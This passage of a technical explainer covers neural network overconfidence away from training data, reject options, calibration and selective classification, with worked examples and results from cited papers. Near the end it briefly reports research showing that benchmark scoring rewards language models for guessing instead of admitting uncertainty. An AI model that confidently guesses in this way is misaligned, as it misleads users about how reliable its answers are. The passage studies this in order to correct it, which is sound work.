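The bound rises as the density falls. In tests on image classifiers, it was computed using only the last layer of ReLU units to keep the calculation manageable. Discarding the test images with the highest bounds raised accuracy on the remaining images from 91–92% to 98–99% on CIFAR-10, and from 70–73% to 90–92% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These figures are averages over many cut-offs.

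The entropy of the network's ordinary output did nearly as well as the density bound. Across tests of detecting OOD images and misclassified familiar ones, the density bound's AUROC averaged 0.007 below the best method in each test, and entropy's averaged 0.014 below. Entropy was slightly better at detecting mistakes on familiar images, while the density bound was better at detecting OOD images. So in these experiments, the networks often gave less confident answers where training examples were sparse. This is consistent with the underdetermination argument, which shows only that the loss doesn't guarantee such behavior. The lack of observations at x = 2 and x = 40 doesn't make the predicted probability at either point more even.

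### More data and the problem of dimension

Collecting labels at x = 2 and x = 40 would settle both predictions. With one input, 81 points spaced one unit apart cover the whole range from −40 to 40. The same spacing takes 6,561 points with two inputs and about 10¹⁹ with ten. An MNIST digit has 784 inputs, one per pixel, so we could not collect enough labels to cover its input space this way.

Real images fill only a small part of that space, so we don't need labels everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether new images usually fall between the training images or outside them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In the three-site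 example, the hull runs from −4 to 4, so x = 2 is interpolation and x = 40 is extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above. For d = 100, that threshold is about 10¹³ points. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains 99.997% of the volume.

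The same thing happens with the features of trained networks. When Balestriero and colleagues chose 10 of a network's 512 features at random, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30 features, at most 14% did. They conclude that networks almost always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right, since networks often do well there.

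Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to measuring the hull in so many dimensions. Suppose the data lie along a curved arc. A new point on the arc between two training points is outside their hull, the straight line joining them, even though it lies between them along the arc. He compressed the 128 features of several image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull.

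Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside a hull when they don't. They showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot can reply that his compression kept the information the classifiers needed to tell the classes apart. But he fitted it to familiar images, and an unfamiliar image might differ from them in the directions the compression discards.

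He also tested whether the hull matters. With 16 numbers instead of eight, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's errors much better than hull membership did. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly. This fits the three-site example, where x = 2 is inside the hull but the loss allows any probability there.

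## What networks do far from their training data

In the three-site example, the classifier becomes more confident as x moves away from the data. A network with many layers and thousands of inputs might behave differently, because the loss doesn't determine its outputs far from the data. Researchers have found that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 1 as we scale up an input without limit. This seems to conflict with another finding, that image classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values than on familiar ones.

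### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input, multiplying the input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as we like. The exceptions have zero volume, just as a line in a plane has zero area. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, as long as the logits remain piecewise linear functions of the input.

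The proof follows an input x along the ray αx as the factor α grows.

1. A ReLU network has finitely many regions in which its logits are linear. Every region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Here v_k lists how steeply the logit rises with each input, and a_k is a constant. Each logit is therefore a straight-line function of α, with slope v_k · x.
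3. One class has the largest slope unless two classes tie. A tie between classes k and l requires (v_k − v_l) · x = 0. If v_k and v_l differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with zero volume.
4. The logit of the class with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other logit, and the gaps grow without limit.

In terms of these gaps, softmax gives the leading class a probability of

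confidence = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes)

Each exponential shrinks to zero as its gap grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose the logits of three classes in the last region are 2α + 1, 1.5α + 9 and −α. At α = 1, the second class leads with a confidence of 0.9994. At α = 16, the first two classes tie, each with a confidence of 0.5. At α = 40, the first class leads by 12, with a confidence of 0.999994. Confidence can therefore fall and then rise again as α grows, and the class that wins far from the data may differ from the one that wins nearby.

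The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes v_k in any region. If two classes did, the gap between their logits would stay constant however far the input moved. The cautious network with bends at x = 10 and x = 20 breaks this condition because both of its logits are flat beyond x = 20, where the probability stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they leave open how training could enforce them.

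The proof holds for any weights that meet the condition, including random ones, so more data or longer training would not remove the effect. It doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, and it doesn't apply to gaps between observations, such as the one at x = 2.

A common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T chosen after training. This can't stop confidence from rising far from the training data, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after division by T. With T = 10, the probability in the three-site example falls from almost 1 to 0.98 at x = 40 but, as with weight decay, it also falls at x = 4, to 0.60. Confidence still reaches 99.9%, at x = 71 instead of x = 7.1.

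Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove a network's high confidence far from its training data. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose features fade with distance from the training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities there.

### Confidence on noise and unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues measured how far an input has to move in practice. They trained ordinary ReLU networks on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then generated images of random noise and searched for the smallest factor that, when multiplied by each image, brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The last column of the table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials.

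The other columns give mean confidence on images with valid pixel values. The "noise" images are blurred random pixels and blurred training images with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues made "adversarial noise" by changing each pixel value of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the confidence as much as possible.

| Training data | Test images | Noise | Adversarial noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
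|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 |

Most of the scaled images were invalid because some of their pixel values exceeded the maximum. The theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, whose pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore cut the excessive values back to the maximum and tested the images again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the training data, still received more than 95% confidence. With a scaling factor of 8.1, about seven-eighths of the pixel values end up at the maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered specks. The adversarial noise shows that meaningless images that receive high confidence also exist close to ordinary noise.

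The results were less extreme on images that had not been altered to raise confidence. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.800 on house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. That is far too high, but lower than the 0.949 on its own test images. Ranking images by confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.850. All four networks had lower mean confidence on every unfamiliar image collection, and on plain noise, than on their test images.

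### Drift towards a constant answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) proposes a general rule behind this drop in confidence. As high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For cross-entropy, this is the share of each class in the training data. In the three-site example it is 0.5, because 150 of the 300 observations belong to class 1.

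Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and a transformer. The shifts included added noise, blur, drawings instead of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. They used three losses:

- Cross-entropy, for ordinary classification.
- Squared error, for networks that predict the reward of each possible answer.
- A Gaussian loss, for networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, together with a standard deviation.

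To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the OOD score rose, the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant generally fell for all three losses.

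The Gaussian networks predicted larger variances as the shift increased, because the best constant answer for a varied set of ages has a large variance. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs just produce smaller outputs. The cross-entropy results alone can't rule that out, because logits near zero give nearly equal probabilities.

Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the OOD score. If a test set contained only the training images with one particular feature, a classifier could easily tell it apart from the full training set, so the score would be high even though every image was familiar. In the text experiment, Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift by keeping only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that had been misclassified. Wrong answers usually come with lower confidence, so this selection may exaggerate the drift.

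A network's output can also move towards the constant answer without reaching it. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, so the constant answer would give each class a probability of 0.1. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested had a mean confidence of 0.800 on images of house numbers, which is much closer to its usual confidence than to 0.1.

Even a network that reverted completely to the constant answer would be cautious only if the classes were fairly balanced. If 99% of the patients in a training set are healthy, the best constant answer is "healthy" with a probability of 0.99. A network that reverted to it would be very confident that a patient unlike any in its data was healthy.

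### How the features shrink

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Training inputs produce features that lie mostly along a few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights shrinks them. This repeats at each layer until little of the input remains and the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features of a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the best constant answer.

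Suppose a classifier's training data contain 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes, and the biases of the three logits are the logarithms of these shares. A clear picture of a fox produces features that add 6 to the fox logit, which makes the probability of "fox" 0.978. If the features are a third as large, they add 2, and the probabilities become 0.43 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.45 for "fox". If the features are zero, the network returns 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

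Kang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified deep ReLU network that has no biases and separates two classes. Gradient descent tends to produce small weights, and in sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix then responds almost entirely to one direction. If an unfamiliar input's features have little component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. They proved that if the network has a single bias, added at the end, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points closest to the boundary. The bias therefore reflects the class proportions of the training set only if those points have about the same proportions.

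The theorem doesn't rule out unfamiliar features that line up with the favored direction, and Kang and colleagues found cases where they do. They altered MNIST digits to make a classifier mislabel them. The features of these adversarial images were larger than those of the originals, and the predictions moved away from the constant.

The second exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions approached the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added scattered bright and dark pixels. The more of these pixels they added, the higher the estimated ages were. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

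Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, explains that a classifier's confidence can be low only when the last layer's feature vector is near a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit. This is because the gap between two classes' logits equals the feature vector's distance from the surface where they tie, multiplied by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

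For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh calculated that any input whose features lie at least 5.07 from every decision boundary receives at least 90% confidence. The training features span a distance of about 10, while possible features span 110, which leaves a lot of room for features far from both the training data and every boundary. When an unfamiliar input's features shrink, they usually move towards a region where the logits are close together, but an input that produces large features can land outside that region.

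### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis describes the same effect in terms of what the features detect. An image classifier learns features that respond to patterns such as fur, wheels or wings. A novel object has fewer of the patterns that any known class requires, so its largest logit tends to be low. On this account, the logit is low because familiar patterns are missing, not because the network has detected anything new.

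In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features had values above 1 on images from those classes, compared with about six on images from the other four. In tests on photographs of everyday objects, features that respond to known objects were also weaker on novel ones, and this accounted for most of the drop in the largest logit.

The hypothesis also predicts two kinds of mistake. A familiar object that is partly hidden loses some of its familiar patterns and may look novel. In one test, the AUROC for separating known from novel objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when blurring obscured the known objects. The opposite mistake can occur when a dog appears beside an unknown animal. The dog supplies all the features of a normal dog picture, so the picture looks familiar despite the unknown animal.

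Classifiers also have difficulty with novel classes that closely resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confuse such classes with familiar ones at high confidence. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network shows a similar pattern. Its mean confidence was 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.492 on grayscale photographs. The letters look most like digits and received the most confidence, even though most of them are not digits in any handwriting style.

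### Using the drift to abstain

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward of each option, rather than class probabilities, and then chose the option with the highest predicted reward. The reward was +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining.

When a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4, and there are ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining earns 0. If the network's predicted rewards on unfamiliar inputs approach −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, abstaining becomes the best option, even though the network never trained on such inputs.

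Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. The reward-predicting network abstained more often on less familiar images, while an ordinary classifier always named its most probable class. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The researchers also built an "oracle" by calibrating a classifier on the unfamiliar test data and choosing the best confidence threshold. The reward-predicting network performed closer to this oracle than to the ordinary classifier.

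The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it could not abstain. With these rewards, naming a class is worthwhile only if its probability exceeds 0.8, so a classifier that abstained below that level would have been a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available, and that they wanted to show how the choice of loss affects decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

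The method also depends on how common each class is in the training data. If 90% of the training cases belong to one class, always naming that class earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 per case. A network that reverted to the best constant answer would then name that class instead of abstaining.

In the three-site example, the method fails at x = 40. The average reward for answering "class 1" is −3.9 at x = −4, −1.5 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 4. These values lie on the line −1.5 + 0.6x, so a straight-line model fits them exactly. It abstains at x = 0 and at x = 2, where it predicts −0.3. At x = 40 it predicts a reward of 22.5 and answers "class 1", although the highest possible reward is 1.

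### Direction and distance

The two patterns are compatible because they come from different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues kept an input's direction fixed and increased its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images whose pixel values stayed in the normal range, which changes the input's direction much more than its size.

A single function can be less confident on some unfamiliar inputs and more confident on others. Suppose the logit for class 1 is 3 times an input's component in a certain direction, and the training examples of class 1 lie one unit from the origin in that direction. Their logit is 3 and their probability is 0.953. A new input that is also one unit from the origin, but at an angle of 80 degrees to the training examples, has a logit of 0.52 and a probability of 0.63, so the unfamiliar direction lowers confidence. Making the new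 input about 13 times as large raises its probability to 0.999.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied the role of input magnitude in infinitely wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. They proved that without normalization, there are training sets for which the expected output grows without limit. But for ReLU networks with very many input dimensions, their analysis suggests that the kernel is nearly constant until inputs become large. Many unfamiliar inputs fall within that range, which may explain why Kang and colleagues saw predictions settle near a constant.

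Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which largely removes the effect of an input's size. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for any training set, the expected output of a trained, infinitely wide network with one layer normalization stays within a finite bound across all inputs. This guarantee depends on gradient descent as well as the architecture, because other weights can fit the same data equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalization.

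They then tested ordinary finite networks on regression, where the task is to predict a number. On one-dimensional curves, networks without normalization continued the trend past the edge of the data, while the outputs of normalized networks levelled off. They also trained networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for the network without it. On small proteins, all the networks explained about 60%.

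Layer normalization can limit a network's confidence without making that confidence depend on the evidence. Suppose we give the three-site network two hidden units, with totals x and −x before the ReLU, and apply layer normalization to those totals. For any positive x, they become 1 and −1. At x = 0 they stay at zero, because practical versions add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With final weights of 3.89 and −3.89, this network fits all three sites and has practically the same loss as before, 0.296. It gives a probability of 0.98 at x = 40, instead of almost 1, but it also gives 0.98 at x = 2.

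*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats growth and drift as two forms of the same failure to work out the rule that produced the data. Where a network has no evidence, it either continues its last linear piece or returns an average of the training data. The paper limits its claim about growing outputs to regression networks without normalization or bounded outputs. It describes drift as more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than a value that is visibly out of range.

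If the maximum reward is 1, a predicted reward of 22.5 is obviously wrong. Softmax hides this kind of error in a classifier because it turns even an enormous logit into a valid probability.

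## Declining to answer when confidence is low

The simplest way for a classifier to represent "I don't know" is to withhold its answer when the largest class probability is below a threshold. Researchers call this a reject option, and it requires no change to the network. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines the first as withholding an answer where the label is ambiguous, and the second as withholding it where there was little or no training data. A confidence threshold handles ambiguity directly, because overlapping classes lower the largest probability. It handles novelty only if the network is also less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

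### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong answer loses b, and abstaining earns s. If the most probable class is right with probability p, answering earns pa − (1 − p)b on average. This is more than s when

p > (b + s) / (a + b)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. With the payoffs from Kang and colleagues' experiment (+1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. The three-site model then makes these decisions:

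| x | Observations | Confidence | Expected payoff of answering, if the model is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Answer |
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | −1.50 | Abstain |
| 2 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.375 | Answer |
| 40 | 0 | almost 1 | almost 1 | Answer |

The model abstains only between x = −1.42 and x = 1.42, around a site with 100 observations. It answers at x = 2 and x = 40, where it has no observations. A higher threshold would help at x = 2, but only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 7. No threshold can make the model abstain at x = 40 and still answer at x = 4, because its confidence is higher at x = 40.

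*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in terms of losses, with the classifier abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In the example above, a wrong answer is 5 worse than a correct one and abstaining is 1 worse, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of error is below 1/5, or 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to show that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If a class has a probability above 0.8, the classifier should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

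An error in the estimated probability matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. A curve that passes through 0.5 at x = 2 fits the three-site data exactly as well as the straight line. If that curve is correct, the average score for answering at x = 2 is −1.5 instead of the expected 0.375. If the true probability there is 0.125, the average score is −3.375.

The proof that Chow's rule is optimal assumes that we know the true class probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can correct for a network that is overconfident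 about some classes and not others. Per-class thresholds can't correct for errors that differ between inputs with the same predicted class, such as x = 4 and x = 40.

### Confidence as a warning signal

Even if a network's probabilities are wrong, they may still be lower on the inputs where it fails. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this on images, text and speech. It used the largest softmax probability as a score and measured how well that score separated correct answers from mistakes, and familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

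For detecting mistakes, the AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on film reviews that the network had to sort into positive and negative. The results for OOD inputs varied more:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
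| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |

In the last two rows, the network labelled each word's part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the weblogs were unusually similar to the newspaper text, so the AUROC of 0.61 partly reflects how little difference there was to detect.

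"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" warns against reading softmax probabilities as the chance of being right. Its MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.91 on pure noise and 0.86 on the digits it got wrong. The network's AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 0.90, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every digit received a confidence of 0.999 and every noise image 0.95, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a classifier that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.8 would answer on every noise image. Since the network's mean confidence on noise was 0.91 and no confidence can exceed 1, more than half of the noise images must have scored above 0.8.

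We must therefore choose the threshold for detecting unfamiliar inputs from the scores themselves. For example, we could set it so that the classifier rejects 5% of familiar inputs. That threshold has no fixed relation to how harmful a mistake is, which determines the threshold in Chow's rule.

Confidence falls when an input makes the classes harder to tell apart, so it works poorly for detecting unfamiliar inputs that don't. In one speech experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to identify speech sounds and then added background noise, such as the sound of a train or a restaurant, to the recordings. The noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Confidence separated the clean recordings from noisy and Chinese ones with an average AUROC of 0.80. An additional module, trained on artificially distorted recordings to recognise abnormal inputs, reached 0.97. The ImageNet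 comparison in *probly* fits the same pattern.

### Temperature scaling

Chow's rule compares a probability with the penalty for declining to answer, so it needs a classifier whose confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were often overconfident. They sorted test cases into 15 groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. It was typically between 4% and 10%, and was 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

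Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated confidence by dividing the logits by a temperature, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy loss on a held-out set of labelled examples. Suppose a two-class network gives 98% confidence to every held-out case but is right on only 90% of them. A confidence of 98% corresponds to a difference of 3.89 between the two logits, and 90% corresponds to a difference of 2.20, so the best temperature is 3.89 / 2.20 = 1.77.

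Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. With two classes, the order of the inputs by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling can't improve the AUROC. It changes only which inputs are above a fixed confidence threshold such as 0.8.

For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible corrections were often no better. One that adjusted the logits with a matrix increased the error to 25.5%, because it had too many parameters for the small held-out set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks before and after temperature scaling, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences in their calibration.

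Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. In the three-site example, the best temperature for new cases from the same sites, with the same class frequencies, would be 1, so the probabilities at x = 2 and x = 40 would not change. A larger held-out set from those sites wouldn't help, because networks that agree at those sites have the same best temperature even if they disagree at x = 40.

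### Trading coverage for accuracy

The penalty for abstaining is often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. The share of cases that the classifier answers is its coverage, and the error rate on those cases is its selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

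If the three-site model answers every case, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 18%. If it abstains at x = 0, coverage falls to 67% and risk to 2%. Answering a random selection of the cases at x = 0 gives coverage and risk between these values. To get a risk of 10%, for example, we answer 40 of the 100 cases there. With the 200 cases at the other two sites, that makes 240 answers, of which 4 + 20 = 24 are wrong.

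Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of strategy is best whether we set a cost for abstaining, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. The classifier should answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, choose at random when it is exactly equal. We therefore only need to find the best order in which to reject cases, and can then use labelled data to choose the cut-off.

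Geifman and El-Yaniv developed an algorithm that finds such a cut-off for a trained network. It takes a target risk and a set of labelled examples that the network has not seen, and searches for a confidence threshold that meets the target. For each threshold it tries, it counts the mistakes among the answered examples and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If m answers contain k mistakes, this upper limit is the error rate b that solves

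sum over j = 0, …, k of C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k mistakes in m answers if the true error rate is b. C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. Because the algorithm tries several thresholds, it divides δ among them.

They set δ to 0.001 and tested the method on image classifiers. The ImageNet rows below come from a 50-layer network. "Five guesses" means an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

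| Images | Target risk | Measured risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.4% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

Plain softmax confidence was enough to get these results. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried ranking the images by how much the output varied when they randomly switched off units in the network, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The two rankings were about equally good on the CIFAR images. When the network answered only for the top-ranked 60% of ImageNet images, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout.

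The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose we test the three-site model with its threshold of 0.8 on 300 new cases, and it makes 4 mistakes in 200 answers. With δ = 0.001, the upper limit on its error rate is 7.2%. Then suppose 10% of later cases come from x = 2, where the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. The model answers all of them and gets half wrong, which raises the error rate across all its answers to 8.9%. This exceeds the 7.2% limit, which was calculated correctly but for a different mix of cases.

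### Choosing a threshold for each class

Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, set thresholds without asking the user for a cost, a target risk or a minimum coverage. They reason that a classifier should not reject more correct answers than wrong ones. For each class, their method tries different thresholds on labelled examples and uses a binomial test to rule out those whose rejected answers are right significantly more than half the time. From the remaining thresholds, it chooses the one that gives the highest accuracy on the answers the classifier keeps.

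On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 88.4% to 97.4%, with the classifier answering 79.7% of the images. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 91.7% and the classifier answered 92.8%. However, these figures come from the same images that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used to choose the thresholds, because they had no separate test set for ImageNet. On another dataset, they chose thresholds using 90,000 images and tested them on 90,000 others, and accuracy was almost the same on both sets (93.4% and 93.2%). ImageNet has 1,000 classes and far fewer labelled examples per class, so its thresholds may not carry over as well to new images.

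The method implies a penalty for wrong answers, even though the user doesn't set one. A stricter version of the test rejected 10.9% of the ImageNet images, and 36.8% of the rejected answers were right. The main version rejected 20.3% of the images, and 52.7% of the rejected answers were right. These figures imply that about 71% of the answers for the additional 9.4% of images were right. Rejecting those answers makes sense if a wrong answer loses 4 points and a right one gains 1, but not if a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains.

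Other methods use the whole output instead of only its largest value. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) average the softmax outputs of all correct predictions for each class. They accept a new answer only if its output is closer to this average than the nearest wrong prediction is. This suits problems such as MNIST, where most correct outputs lie far from any mistake. At x = 4 in the three-site example, the two wrong cases have the same output as the 98 correct ones, so no distance can separate them.

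Any method that decides whether to answer using only the network's output must make the same decision for inputs that have the same output. The three-site network with layer normalization outputs 0.98 at x = 2, x = 4 and x = 40, so no output threshold or measure of distance between outputs could make it answer at x = 4 and abstain at the other two.

### Learning to abstain during training

A threshold applies only after the network has learned from every example, including unpredictable ones. In *IDK*, the atmospheric scientist Elizabeth Barnes describes networks that can abstain during training. The idea came from her exams, where students may write "IDK" and hand in a solution the next day for half credit. By Chow's rule, a student who is sure to solve the problem overnight should answer during the exam only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

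Barnes reports that networks learn predictable relationships better when they can abstain during training. She illustrates this with data in which some points lie along a line and others form a shapeless cloud. A straight line fitted to all the points predicts most of them badly, but a network that can abstain on the cloud can fit the remaining points closely. She developed the approach with Randal Barnes for climate prediction, where some states of the atmosphere are much more predictable than others. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021) applies the approach to classification and builds on an abstention loss that Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed in 2019.

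Suppose each abstention in the three-site example gives a fixed loss of 0.3. The lowest average cross-entropy loss from answering is 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.10 at x = −4 and x = 4, so training favours abstaining at x = 0 and answering at the other two sites. But the loss contains no term for x = 2 or x = 40. A network that abstains from x = −1 to x = 1 therefore has the same loss as one that abstains from x = −3 to x = 3, and the loss doesn't encourage either network to abstain at x = 40. This training teaches a network to recognise inputs that resemble unpredictable training examples, which is useful for noisy data but doesn't solve the problem of missing data.

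### Guessing in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as its classes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that models that predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual ways of training and testing these models reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", the threshold in Chow's rule is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. The 2025 paper proposes changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. For example, if a wrong answer lost 4 points, guessing would be worthwhile only when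 the chance of being right was above 80%. To benefit from such scoring, a model would still need a good estimate of that chance. The probability of the next token doesn't provide this directly, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

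## Adding a "none of the above" answer and training on outliers

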